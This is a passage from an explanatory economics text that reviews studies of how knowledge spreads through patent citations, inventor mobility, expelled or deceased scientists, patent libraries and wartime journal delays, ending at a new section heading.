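If 10% of the patents citing a Boston invention come from Boston, compared with 6% of the control patents, the four-point difference suggests that being nearby helped. Jaffe and colleagues started from two sets of American patents, with applications dating from 1975 and 1980, and found that the patents citing them came disproportionately from the same country, state and metropolitan area. The effect was especially clear at the metropolitan level, and it faded over time.

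The result depends on how closely the controls resemble the citing patents. Jaffe and colleagues matched them by three-digit technology class, the broadest level of the American classification, which can group very different inventions together. If inventors in a narrow specialty cluster in one city, controls from the wider field will be more scattered, and the clustering will look like a spillover. Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005) made this objection in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers* and repeated the test with much finer subclasses. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* that localisation within the United States disappeared when the control had to share a detailed subclass with both the citing patent and the original patent.

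In a published comment, Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005) criticised Thompson and Fox-Kean's sample as too small, since it started from only 2,724 patents, all granted in one month. Kwon and colleagues therefore repeated the strict test on 44,016 patents from the whole of 1976 and got the same null result. But for patents granted in 1986, 1996 and 2006, they found significant localisation whichever control they used, and it grew over time. Thompson and Fox-Kean's objection therefore holds for the mid-1970s but much less for later decades. Strict matching may also hide some of the knowledge flow the test is supposed to detect, because the inventor of a very similar patent used as a control may have learned from the original without citing it.

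Patent examiners also add citations, which is another complication, but Thompson (2006), in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, used them as a benchmark. A patent's examiner and inventor deal with the same technology, but only the inventor has local colleagues and acquaintances. Thompson found that inventors' citations were 20% more likely than examiners' citations to go to a patent from the same country. For American inventors, they were 25% more likely to go to one from the same state or metropolitan area. This comparison needs no control patents, so it independently supports the view that being nearby helps knowledge spread.

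Jaffe and de Rassenfosse's survey of the method discusses four pitfalls: differences between patent offices, effects of time and technology, the influence of examiners, and strategic behaviour by applicants, who may leave out a reference on purpose. Singh and Agrawal thought that examiners' citations could help by filling in some of what inventors omit. They also could not have excluded these citations, because the data for their period did not mark them in machine-readable form. An examiner has no obvious reason to cite an inventor's old patents more often after the inventor changes employer, unless the new employer's inventions have become more like the inventor's own. Examiners' citations are therefore more likely to make a rise in citations after a move harder to detect than to create one.

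### Do ideas stay local because people do?

Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, brought job moves into this debate with a study of the semiconductor industry. They found that knowledge stayed within a region more when more people moved between its firms. This fits the usual account of Silicon Valley, where engineers changed jobs unusually often. But comparing regions cannot show that the engineers carried the ideas, because firms in a busy region also share suppliers, customers and gossip.

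Stefano Breschi and Francesco Lissoni examined individual patent citations in *"Cross-Firm" Inventors and Social Networks* (2005). When an inventor leaves company A for company B and patents something there that builds on her earlier work, her new patent cites her old one. The citation looks like knowledge passing between companies because the patents have different owners, but the inventor is citing herself. Breschi and Lissoni call this a personal self-citation. They also describe a less direct effect, in which the inventor links her new colleagues at B to her old ones at A, and the two teams may then cite each other's patents.

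Breschi and Lissoni repeated the test of Jaffe and colleagues on Italian inventors and got similar results, then separated the citations that involved movers and their networks. In a related paper, they found that the localisation of citations tended to vanish among patents whose inventors had no such link. *Mobility of skilled workers and coinvention networks* (Breschi and Lissoni, 2009) used American inventors' applications to the European Patent Office in drugs, biotechnology and other fields. Being nearby made much less difference once they had allowed for movers and for the network of co-inventors that moves create. Their explanation is that mobile researchers usually change employer without changing city, so their contacts stay local as well.

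If Breschi and Lissoni are right, much of what economists had called spillover isn't spillover in the strict sense, because a company that gets an idea by employing the person who had it pays for the idea, at least partly, through her salary. Zucker and Darby had drawn a similar conclusion about firms and star scientists. But people who have patented together usually work on the same narrow problems and would often cite each other's work anyway, so some of what Breschi and Lissoni attribute to personal links may be similarity of subject. Thompson and Fox-Kean had the same concern.

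Jaeyong Song, Almeida and Geoffrey Wu found in *Learning by Hiring* (2003) that recruits built on their previous firm's ideas more often than colleagues who had never worked there. Lori Rosenkopf and Almeida compared pairs of firms in *Overcoming Local Search Through Alliances and Mobility* (2003) and found that more knowledge later passed between two firms if more inventors had moved between them.

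Both results are consistent with people carrying know-how, but neither rules out other explanations. Firms in the same line of business hire from one another and cite one another, whether or not the hiring causes the citing. Singh and Agrawal describe two ways this can mislead researchers. An unusually good inventor produces widely cited patents and also gets more job offers. A company that has decided to enter a field will recruit from it and will probably study its patents at the same time. In either case the company's hiring and citations rise together, and a researcher who compares citations only after the move will credit all of them to the recruit. Rosenkopf and Almeida recognized this problem and called for studies that follow firms over time.

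### Comparing changes instead of levels

Singh and Agrawal took up that request. They started with American patents from the application years 1981 to 1990 and kept the 3,976 whose sole inventor moved to another firm between the third and tenth year after the application. They matched each one with a control patent from the same three-digit class and application year, whose sole inventor worked at a different firm and did not move in the following 12 years. They didn't take controls from the recruit's old employer because she probably knew about her colleagues' inventions too and might have brought that knowledge along. For both patents in each pair, they then counted the citations from the firm that hired the recruit in each of 12 years.

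The average number of citations per patent per year was as follows.

| | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Control patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |
| Gap between them | 0.0089 | 0.0335 | +0.0246 |

These numbers are small because they measure citations from a single firm to a single patent in one year. For a hundred patents, 0.0140 means between one and two citations a year, and 0.0396 means about four.

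After the move, the hiring firm cited the recruit's patents more than six times as often as the controls. But it had already been citing them nearly three times as often before it hired her, because it was interested in her work, her work was better than average, or both. More than a quarter of the later gap existed before the move.

To remove this head start, Singh and Agrawal used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group, here the recruits' patents, with the change in a similar untreated group over the same period. The recruits' patents gained 0.0256 citations a year. The controls gained 0.0010, presumably because the firm was becoming slightly more interested in the field as a whole. The difference, 0.0246 citations a year, is the estimated effect of the move.

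They made the same comparison with a regression, which can adjust for more things at once. In simplified form it is:

C = p + g + y + a × After + b × (Recruit × After) + error

C is the number of citations a patent receives from the hiring firm in a given year. Each patent has its own constant, p, which absorbs everything about the patent that stays the same, such as how good the invention is. The terms g and y adjust for the patent's age and the calendar year, since both affect how often patents are cited. "After" equals 1 in the years after the move and 0 before it, and a control patent takes the move date of the patent it is matched with. "Recruit" equals 1 for recruits' patents and 0 for controls. So a is the rise after the move that both groups share, and b is the extra rise for the recruits' patents.

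The estimate of b was 0.0283. These patents received 0.0140 citations a year before the move, so the estimate amounts to a rise of 202%, or roughly a tripling. The adjustments make it somewhat larger than the result of the simple subtraction. In the published article, which has the same title, Singh and Agrawal (2011) put the rise at 219%.

### How far to trust the estimate

Difference-in-differences allows the two groups to start at different levels, but it assumes that without the move, citations to both would have changed by the same amount. This can't be tested directly, but we can check whether citations to the two groups were changing in parallel before the move. In the two years before the move, the hiring firm's citations to the recruits' patents had already begun to rise relative to the controls, by about a quarter as much as they rose later. Some firms may therefore have turned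 towards a recruit's field before hiring her.

Singh and Agrawal responded with stricter controls. A control now also had to resemble the recruit's patent in how often other patents and the hiring firm had each cited it before the move, how many patents its inventor already had, how long she had been patenting, and how long the patent office had taken to grant it. They found such a match for 2,543 of the 3,976 patents. In this sample, the hiring firm had cited the recruits' patents and the controls equally often before the move, and the early rise was gone. The estimate of b barely changed, at 0.0296.

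This makes it much less likely that the rise merely continues an existing trend. However, the hiring firm had, on average, cited the patents without a match more often before the move than those with one. The stricter sample therefore leaves out some of the inventors whose work the firm already knew, who may be typical of deliberate recruitment.

The stricter sample also shows that the headline percentage depends heavily on the baseline. Its patents had received only 0.0022 citations a year from the hiring firm before the move, so the same gain of about 0.03 is an increase of more than 1,300% instead of 202%. The absolute gain, roughly three extra citations a year per hundred patents, is more stable. In the first sample, the hiring firm cited a given patent in only about 1.8% of the yearly observations, so a few patents account for the gain, and a typical recruit's earlier invention leaves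 no trace in the new firm's patent citations.

Kwon and colleagues point out that Singh and Agrawal still matched patents only by three-digit class. Following the same patents over time removes any permanent difference between a recruit's specialty and the wider class. But it does not correct for a firm moving into that specialty in the year it hires her, because the firm's citations to her patents will then rise more than its citations to the controls.

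### Who in the firm uses the recruit's ideas?

The phrase "learning by hiring" suggests that a firm's existing staff come to use what a recruit knew when she arrived. A rise in the firm's citations to her earlier patents does not show this, because her own new patents now count as the firm's. Singh and Agrawal therefore looked at who made the citing inventions. The table splits the gain of 0.0296 in the stricter sample. The shares for the recruit and for her collaborators were calculated by subtraction.

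| Inventors of the citing patent | Extra citations per patent per year | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| The recruit, alone or with others | 0.0135 | 46% |
| People who had earlier patented with her, without her | 0.0066 | 22% |
| Everyone else at the firm | 0.0095 | 32% |

Almost half of the gain came from the recruit building on her own earlier ideas. Only about a third came from people who had never patented with her. Singh and Agrawal concluded that much of what other researchers had called learning by hiring was better described as hiring to use the recruit's ideas. A company can benefit greatly from a new engineer without anyone else there learning what she knows.

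They also expected the inventor's share of her new firm's citations to her earlier patents to shrink as colleagues picked up her know-how, but it hardly did. The firm's use of her ideas jumped when she moved, and she accounted for about half of the increase straight away. For at least eight years, she still made more than a third of those citations.

Their claim that almost half of the gain "has nothing to do with learning at all" goes too far. They counted a citing patent as the recruit's own whenever she was one of its inventors, even if several established employees had worked on it with her. Zucker and her colleagues believed that newcomers learned gene splicing by working in a team, and some of those employees probably learned something too. So the 46% is better read as an upper limit on the share that involved no learning. People also know their own patents better than anyone else's,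 so they may cite them even when the connection is slight.

The reason the recruit's share stays so high is less clear. Even if her know-how were hard to put into words, her colleagues could probably learn it fairly quickly. The laser builders and the Glasgow physicists picked up difficult techniques within months, and sometimes within a week, by working beside people who knew them. Her colleagues can also read her patents. A simpler explanation is that firms divide up the work. The recruit continues in her specialty because the firm hired her for it, and most of her colleagues have no reason to take it up. Singh and Agrawal also point out that teaching takes time both sides could spend inventing, so a low level of sharing is not necessarily a failure of management.

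Either way, the hiring firm depends on her. The economist Herbert Simon warned in 1991 against speaking of an organisation as "knowing" something without asking whose head the knowledge is in, because it may leave when that person does. Singh and Agrawal add that a recruit with other offers can use this dependence to bargain for a larger part of what her ideas earn. The firm may then gain less from hiring her than its citations suggest, just as biotechnology firms had to give founding scientists a large share of the company. Her old employer still owns the patents, which may be worth more now that another firm is building on them, and ideas can also flow back if she stays in touch with former colleagues.

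Citations also miss some of what a recruit brings. An engineer who knows how to keep a production line running, or which approaches have already failed, may help her new firm a great deal without causing any extra citations. In Singh and Agrawal's data, hiring firms also cited the control patents slightly more after a move, and much of this increase came from the recruit's own patents. They suggest that a recruit may increase a firm's absorptive capacity, which is its ability, built up through its own research, to recognise and use outside knowledge. They call this speculative, since the firm may instead have been shifting towards the recruit's field.

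The most serious limitation is that firms choose whom to hire. Singh and Agrawal estimated the effect of hiring the people firms wanted, who were probably those whose ideas suited them best. A firm that hired an inventor at random, or hired one more than it does now, should expect a smaller gain. The method also could not distinguish the effect of a hire from a case where the firm began using the inventor's ideas at the same time for another reason. Singh and Agrawal therefore prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of a recruit's ideas, not that it causes it. For firmer evidence, they recommend studying events that firms and inventors did not choose, such as a plant closure, a change in the law on noncompete agreements (contracts that bar an employee from joining or founding a rival for a set time), or the death of a close colleague.

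## What happens to knowledge when eminent scientists move, are expelled or die?

Singh and Agrawal could not rule out that firms hire people whose ideas the firms were about to use anyway, so economists have looked for departures that had little to do with anyone's research plans. Governments have expelled scientists because of their ancestry, and scientists die at times nobody chose. If a field or department then changes while similar ones do not, the most likely reason is the scientist's arrival or absence.

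Voluntary moves between universities are a weaker test than expulsions and deaths, but a stronger one than ordinary hiring. A university recruits a professor partly for her ideas, so its later interest in them proves little. But the firms near her old laboratory usually had no say in whether she left. If they stop using her earlier work after she leaves, her presence probably mattered to them.

### Professors who change universities

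Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2012), in *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space*, followed 9,483 elite life scientists in American academic institutions. Elite scientists were those who ranked near the top for research funding, citations or patents, belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, or held one of several prestigious awards. The economists reconstructed each career from CVs, biographies and obituaries, which avoids the gaps in patent records. Of these scientists, 2,894 moved to another academic institution at least 50 miles away between 1975 and 2004.

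They counted citations only to articles and patents from before the move. A new laboratory cannot improve an article that is already in print, so better work does not explain a change in who cites it. They paired each article with one by an elite scientist who had not moved. Both articles had appeared in the same journal in the same year, with a similar number of authors and a similar citation record up to the move. They paired patents in much the same way. Then, like Singh and Agrawal, they used the difference-in-differences method, comparing how citations to the two members of each pair changed.

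To see where the citations came from, the economists drew a circle with a 25-mile radius around the old employer and another around the new one. Scientists who stayed had no new employer, so the economists assigned each of them a destination picked at random from the places where movers went.

About 95% of citations from one article to another come from academics, so they mostly reflect academics using each other's work. Citations in patents come mainly from companies, which made more than 80% of them in this sample. The table gives the change in citations per year after a move, for every hundred articles or patents, compared with the controls. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5% level or better.

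| Type of citation | Near the old employer | Near the new employer |
|---|---|---|
| Article citing an article | +2.6 | +6.9* |
| Patent citing an article | −2.6* | +0.7 |
| Patent citing a patent | −12.1* | +4.1* |

After scientists moved, academics near their old laboratory kept citing their articles about as often as before. Inventors near it cited the scientists' patents less, and the decline was still continuing ten years later. At the new location, academic citations to the old articles rose, peaked two years after the move and then slowly declined.

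Azoulay and his co-authors concluded in the abstract of their 2011 working paper that knowledge may need more face-to-face interaction to reach industry than to reach academics. They suggest that most firms have limited absorptive capacity and so have to talk a finding through with the scientist before developing it into a product. Those conversations are easier when the scientist works nearby. This fits the biotechnology studies, in which firms gained most when their own staff worked with a star.

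However, the evidence about industry is weaker than the contrast in the table suggests. Local citations to the movers' patents began to fall almost four years before the move, although this early decline is small and imprecise. By the year before the move, these patents had received an average of 0.37 local citations each, compared with 0.56 for the controls. Nearby firms may already have been losing interest, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that this could be why some scientists left. The fall in patent citations to articles is much smaller and hard to see in the year-by-year estimates.

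There is a similar problem at the new location. Before the move, the movers' articles already averaged 0.62 citations there, compared with 0.36 for the controls at their randomly chosen destinations. By the end of the period the movers' articles had more than twice as many citations as the controls, but much of that lead predated the move, because universities recruit people whose work they already follow.

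The steady academic citations at the old location are also hard to interpret. Azoulay and colleagues note that academics may keep citing a famous colleague out of habit or courtesy. A citation also shows only that the author knows of the work, and as with the TEA laser, a department could keep citing a departed professor's articles after losing the ability to do her experiments.

Surprisingly, location seemed to matter more after the internet arrived. Articles published from 1995 to 2003 gained 16.4 citations a year per hundred articles at the author's new location, compared with 4.6 for articles from 1975 to 1994. If access to the text were the main obstacle, online journals should have made the author's location less important. Azoulay and colleagues warn that other things changed over the same period.

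The study excluded scientists who took jobs in industry, so it does not show what a company gains by hiring a professor. It does suggest that a company can lose something when a professor it never employed moves away.

### Do former colleagues stay in touch?

A place may also keep learning from a scientist's new work after she leaves. In *Gone But Not Forgotten*, Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006) studied American patents that inventors applied for in 1989 and 1990, after moving. According to Azoulay and colleagues' summary, the inventor's previous location accounted for 50% more of the citations to these patents than it would have if she had never lived there. Agrawal and his co-authors attributed the extra citations to lasting social relationships, since the inventor was no longer around to talk to. Some of them may instead reflect a shared specialty, the problem that Thompson and Fox-Kean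 raised about local citations.

These lingering citations and the falling patent citations at the old location can both be real if moving away weakens a connection without ending it, because the two studies made different comparisons. Azoulay and colleagues compared movers with scientists who stayed, while Agrawal and his co-authors compared movers with inventors who had never lived in the place. Azoulay and colleagues also found that academics at the old location cited the movers' later articles slightly less than similar articles by scientists who stayed, by under one citation a year on average.

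### German chemists in America

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university staff. After annexing Austria in 1938, it dismissed scientists there too. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, used these dismissals to study what the refugees brought to the United States. They focused on chemistry because chemists patent much of what they invent. Émigré physicists helped build the atomic bomb, but they rarely patented, and much of their work was secret.

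The authorities dismissed 93 of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, and 26 of those dismissed went on to work in the United States. The 535 chemists held American patents in 166 classes of technology. The émigrés had patented in 60 of these classes, and only other German chemists had patented in the remaining 106. If American inventors had simply been catching up with German chemistry in general, their patenting should have grown by about the same amount in both groups of classes.

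In the émigré classes, American inventors' patents rose from 149 per class a year before 1933 to 287 afterwards, excluding the émigrés' own patents. In the other classes, they rose from 218 to 249. After adjusting for foreign patenting, the age of each class and agreements between firms to pool their patents, Moser and colleagues estimated that the émigrés' arrival added 75 patents per class a year, or 31% of the average in the other classes.

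The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow in America anyway, so Moser and colleagues predicted the émigrés' fields from the classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933. Chemists in Germany in the 1920s could hardly have chosen their subjects by predicting what would grow in America after their expulsion. This instrumental-variables method gave a larger increase of 71%.

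The larger figure makes sense if the émigrés ended up in fields where American research was weak. Historical accounts support this, since anti-Semitism kept Jewish chemists out of some of the best positions. DuPont, for example, turned down the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. But the result is less secure when the analysis allows each class its own long-run growth trend, because many of the yearly estimates then become statistically indistinguishable from zero.

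Moser and colleagues also followed 210,410 American inventors who had already patented in these classes before 1933. Those who worked mainly in émigré fields did no better afterwards than the others. The extra patenting came from newcomers, with about 58 more inventors entering each émigré class every year than would otherwise have done so, which is 35% of average entry into the other classes. Three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. The version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014 reports the same mechanism.

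This is what we would expect if chemists learned the émigrés' methods by training with them. Established inventors have little reason to switch speciality, but students have to learn one and may choose that of an impressive teacher. The patents of 47 people who patented jointly with an émigré are direct evidence of such links. These people had eight patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards, 83% of which were entirely in émigré fields. Another 154 people patented with one of those 47, and 72% of their 1,529 later patents were also entirely in émigré fields. NBER's summary *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014) describes this as a chain in which young scientists trained by the émigrés went on to train others.

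But the chain accounts for very little of the increase. An extra 75 patents a year in 60 classes from 1933 to 1970 comes to about 170,000. The 47 collaborators and their own collaborators had about 2,100 patents after 1933, or 1% to 2% of the increase, even allowing for patents that count in more than one class. Only 13 émigrés had American patents. Some of the rest may come from chemists who read the émigrés' work, or from students and colleagues who never patented with them. Other forces may also have favoured these classes after 1933. The study is good evidence that the émigrés' fields grew faster and that newcomers were responsible, but much weaker evidence that know-how passing from person to person caused most of the growth.

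### Soviet mathematicians

The Soviet Union's collapse also sent scientists to America, with a very different effect on the people already there. Borjas and Doran (2012) compared American mathematicians in the fields where Soviet émigrés worked with those in other fields. According to Moser and colleagues, the study found that Americans in the émigrés' fields published less in top journals after the émigrés arrived, and that some moved into other fields to avoid competing with them.

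American mathematicians probably published less because journal space and other resources were fixed in the short run, so a Soviet mathematician's article could take the place of an American's. They may still have learned a good deal from their new colleagues. Patents have no such limit, so they are a better test of whether knowledge spread, but German chemists did not raise the output of established American inventors either. Both cases count against the idea that working in the same field as an eminent newcomer is enough to make an experienced researcher more productive.

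### The departments they left

Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2012) studied the departments that had lost these scientists, using data on physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German and Austrian universities at seven points between 1926 and 1980. The losses were very uneven. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians and almost 10% of its chemists, but none of its physicists. The dismissed scientists were also unusually good. In physics, they made up 15% of the scientists, but their articles received 64% of the citations to physicists' pre-1933 work.

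Allied bombing during the war destroyed many university science buildings, again unevenly, so Waldinger could compare losing people with losing laboratories. In the short run, losing 10% of its staff reduced a department's research output by about 0.21 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its facilities reduced it by about 0.05. The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980. The article published in 2016 reports nearly identical short-run figures.

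Waldinger estimated that the dismissals led the affected departments to publish 9,576 fewer articles in top journals between 1933 and 1980, a loss of about a third of their output. The dismissed scientists accounted for only 1,181 of these, so most of the loss came from changes in the departments after they had gone. One possible explanation is that their colleagues could no longer learn from them.

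In *Peer effects in science* (2011), Waldinger used data for 1925 to 1938 on scientists who stayed in Germany and found no sign that losing colleagues, even very good ones, affected their productivity. His comparison between departments would be misleading if people had already been avoiding their Jewish colleagues before 1933, because there would have been little contact to lose. Onozuka (2012), in a Japanese review of the study, considers such avoidance unlikely because most researchers did not know whether their colleagues had Jewish grandparents.

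The lasting effect was a fall in the quality of the people the departments hired later. Good scientists attract other good scientists and are better at choosing them, so a department that loses several may recruit less well for decades. This is a large loss, but it isn't a loss of know-how in the sense of a technique that nobody left behind can perform.

Doctoral students did suffer. The abstract of another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of the local faculty was very important for students, while established professors depended on their co-authors, who might work anywhere. This fits the idea that contact matters most while someone is learning a craft, though students may also have suffered because they had nobody to supervise them or recommend them for jobs. For professors, the finding suggests that contact helps when people work on the same problem, and that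 being in the same department adds little.

These results all come from publications in top journals, which measure whether people produced good research, not whether a department could still carry out a particular technique. The study of colleagues also stops five years after the first dismissals, so it could have missed slower losses. And unlike the scientists in the TEA laser laboratories, the professors who stayed were already skilled in their own fields and had no particular need to copy their dismissed colleagues' work.

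### When a star dies

A scientist who moves takes her know-how with her but can still correspond with former colleagues. A scientist's death ends both the work and the contact, so it should show most clearly what other people depended on. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the collaborators of prominent life scientists who had died. Moser and colleagues cite it as evidence that researchers benefit greatly from working with such scientists. Together with Waldinger's results on co-authors, it suggests that eminent scientists matter most to the people who work with them directly.

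Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, asked what happens to everyone else in a field when an eminent scientist dies. Of 12,935 elite American life scientists, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or receiving grants. Their median age at death was 61. About 41% of the deaths were sudden. This matters because a scientist with a long illness may hand over her projects, and her colleagues have time to prepare.

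To define each star's field, the economists took the articles from her final five years that listed her last, as the head of the laboratory. A search algorithm then found other articles on similar topics by comparing titles, abstracts and subject keywords. The algorithm did not use citations or collaborations, so a field could include people who had never had contact with the star. The economists compared these fields with similar ones whose stars had not died.

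After a star's death, her collaborators published fewer articles in the field, while people who had never collaborated with her published many more. Most of the newcomers came from other fields. They drew on different earlier research, and their articles were disproportionately likely to be among the most highly cited. The increase in newcomers' articles was greatest where the star had been especially accomplished.

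If the field had depended on know-how that only the star and her team had, its output should have fallen, or at least advanced more slowly. Instead, outsiders seem to have held back until she was gone. Azoulay and his co-authors found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep others out. They think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in her own field.

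This does not prove that the know-how was unimportant. The newcomers brought different ideas, so they may have replaced the star's approach without learning it. Her methods could have declined while the field as a whole did well. The fall in her collaborators' output is consistent with that, but equally consistent with the loss of her grants and reputation, or with collaborators choosing to work on something else.

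Know-how may also have helped to keep outsiders away. Azoulay and his co-authors suggest that a close-knit team can control entry to a field if its techniques remain partly tacit. They found suggestive evidence that fewer outsiders entered after a star's death where the field centred on a narrow set of techniques or ideas, or where the star's collaborators worked closely together. Entry was also weaker where those collaborators had influence over funding or publication. In such fields the star's collaborators probably kept the know-how, as the natural excludability of gene splicing would lead us to expect.

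The evidence that scientists' knowledge is a key determinant of research productivity is much stronger for students and collaborators than for colleagues or the wider field. A life scientist who enters a dead star's field without having worked with the star has to rely on their own training, other people's help and the star's publications. Economists often treat all these findings as support for the general claim. *The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026), for example, cites both the 2010 study of collaborators and Waldinger's work on students as evidence for it.

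## When are publications enough?

Industrial researchers may often learn from publications without any contact with the authors, as outsiders had to when they entered a star scientist's field after the star's death. The studies described so far would largely miss this because they follow movers, collaborators and émigrés. An engineer who reads an article and sees how to use it, but never meets its author, leaves no job move or joint publication for economists to track.

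Evidence that know-how can travel without people comes from surveys asking firms and professors how knowledge reaches industry, and from economists' studies of events that suddenly changed what people could read.

### What managers and professors report

*Links and Impacts* (Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh, 2002) used the 1994 Carnegie Mellon Survey of industrial research and development (R&D) to study how research at universities and government laboratories reaches American manufacturers. The key channels were published papers and reports, public conferences and meetings, informal exchanges of information, and consulting. Hiring graduates was not among them. Nelson (2009), a different Nelson, summarises the result as showing that publications are the dominant channel.

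Cohen thought the survey also corrected a common belief that university and government research matters in only one or two industries. In *Impact of Public Research Pervasive Across Manufacturing Sector, Says Management Science Study* (2002), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, he called the contribution of this research "pervasive". If he is right, biotechnology's reliance on a few hundred stars may be a poor guide to the rest of manufacturing.

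Still, the other three channels on the list all involve people talking to one another, and a consultant is often a professor the firm pays to explain something. A high rating for publications also doesn't show that they were enough. A firm might read hundreds of articles for every consultant it hires, rate articles higher, and still need the consultant for the one technique its staff could not get to work.

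Cohen, Nelson and Walsh also found that public research suggested new projects and helped complete existing ones to roughly the same extent. This matters because an article can give a firm an idea without telling it how to carry the idea out. Larger firms and start-ups benefited more than other firms, even after allowing for industry. Large firms can afford staff who keep up with the journals, and many start-ups have founders who come from a university and already know its research.

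*Putting patents in context* (Agrawal and Henderson, 2009; first published in 2002) examined the same flow of knowledge from the university's side, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Nelson, the professors interviewed for it considered publications two and a half times as important as patents for passing on knowledge. The ratio doesn't show how either compares with consulting or with students who take jobs in industry. Professors may also overestimate how many firms read their articles.

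Agrawal and Henderson found that the firms citing MIT's papers were generally not the firms citing its patents. Studies such as Singh and Agrawal's, which trace knowledge through patents citing other patents, may therefore miss many firms that learned mainly from articles.

### Patent libraries

Surveys record opinions, and people may forget where they got an idea. A better test is to change what some people can read and keep everything else the same. The American patent office came close to doing this between 1975 and 1997.

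Before the internet, an inventor who wanted to search the full text of American patents had to go to the patent office near Washington, pay an agent, or visit one of the libraries with a patent collection. There were 20 such libraries in 1975, mostly in the industrial Midwest and on the East Coast. The office then set out to have at least one in every state, and reached that goal in 1997. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) used this expansion to measure the value of reading patents. A patent gives its holder the same rights throughout the country, so a new library changed only how easily people nearby could consult the documents.

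Furman and colleagues compared 45 new patent libraries with 267 other libraries in the same states that already held federal government documents and could plausibly have taken on patents too. They counted patents by inventors living within 15 miles of each library in the five years before and after the opening. Using difference-in-differences, they found that patenting rose by about 3.2 more patents a year per 100,000 residents near the new libraries than near the others, an increase of about 18%. Other versions of the estimate ranged from 8% to 20%. The effect was much weaker more than 50 miles away, about the limit of commuting distance.

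Libraries had to apply to join the programme, but librarians are unlikely to have timed their applications to match an expected local boom in invention. Patenting near the two groups of libraries followed similar trends before the openings, and the order of openings looks haphazard. Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, got their libraries before San Francisco and New Haven. Some librarians told Furman and colleagues that the annual training course in Washington had attracted them. The economists accept, however, that they cannot rule out such timing.

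They also looked for signs that inventors were learning from the documents, not just meeting one another in the reading room. The effect was strongest in chemistry, where earlier surveys had found that patents contain specific and valuable information. Most of the extra patents used words that were new to patents from the region but already in use elsewhere in the country. New and established inventors benefited about equally, which would be surprising if the libraries had mainly helped people find partners. According to the abstract of the 2018 working paper, the effect disappeared once the internet arrived, as would be expected if it came from access to the text.

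This is probably the cleanest evidence that people can invent from written knowledge without contact with its source. The librarians who helped readers search had no experience of making the inventions. It is less clear what readers did with the text. An extra patent may come from an inventor who followed an earlier patent's instructions, or from one who took an idea and developed it with skills she already had, which might have been all she needed in her own field.

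Furman and colleagues describe a similar finding by Daniel Gross, who studied patents that the American government kept secret during the Second World War. The longer an invention had been secret, the less later patents cited it, and words from secret chemical patents were less likely to appear in catalogues of chemical products. Withholding these patents seems to have slowed the inventions' use in commercial products as well as their influence on other inventors.

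### The journals that arrived late

The First World War cut scientists off from foreign research. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the delay from the arrival stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each journal issue. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s still about 100. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. Disruption within Germany caused part of the German delay, since a German physics journal also reached the University of Heidelberg later than before, but the delay at Harvard was far longer.

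World War I divided the leading scientific countries into the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the other side fell by 22 percentage points, or about 85%, relative to research from home. The likelier reason is that scientists didn't know about the new work, not that they refused to cite the enemy for political reasons. A political refusal should also have reduced citations to the enemy's older work, but citations to foreign research from before the war did not fall disproportionately.

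To find out whether this made them less productive, Iaria and colleagues compared fields within the same country. Before the war, American biochemists had relied on leading research (work that ended up among the 1% most cited) from the other camp, while American biologists had relied on leading research from home. Both groups experienced the same war, but only the biochemists lost access to the work they depended on. After 1914, the biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year than would be expected from the biologists' record. Across all fields and countries, scientists in the biochemists' position also produced less research that earned a Nobel Prize nomination and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

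The loss of the very best work mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research suffered at least twice the decline of those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. The results held when the economists allowed for changes in each field, camp and year, and when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at unusual rates.

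But the war also stopped scientists from meeting. There were 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Allied scientists then boycotted their former enemies. German mathematicians, who had sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912, sent none in 1920 or 1924. The boycott gradually weakened and ended in 1926, and by 1927 journals from Germany reached Harvard at almost their pre-war speed. Scientists lost and regained access to journals and meetings at much the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

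Losing access to publications probably hurt most scientists more than losing contact with colleagues abroad. A 1914 directory lists 15,891 university scientists in the five fields the economists studied, and only a small minority can have attended congresses abroad. But the output of the more productive half fell 5 to 15 times as much, in absolute terms, as that of the less productive half. Iaria and colleagues conclude that good scientists make more use of leading research. The best scientists were also the most likely to have friends and collaborators in other countries, so some of their loss may have come from missing conversations.

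Published papers are now easy to obtain, and Iaria and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty is working out which of the millions published each year matter. A colleague who knows the field can help with that, even when everyone has access to the same journals.

### Manuals in Japanese

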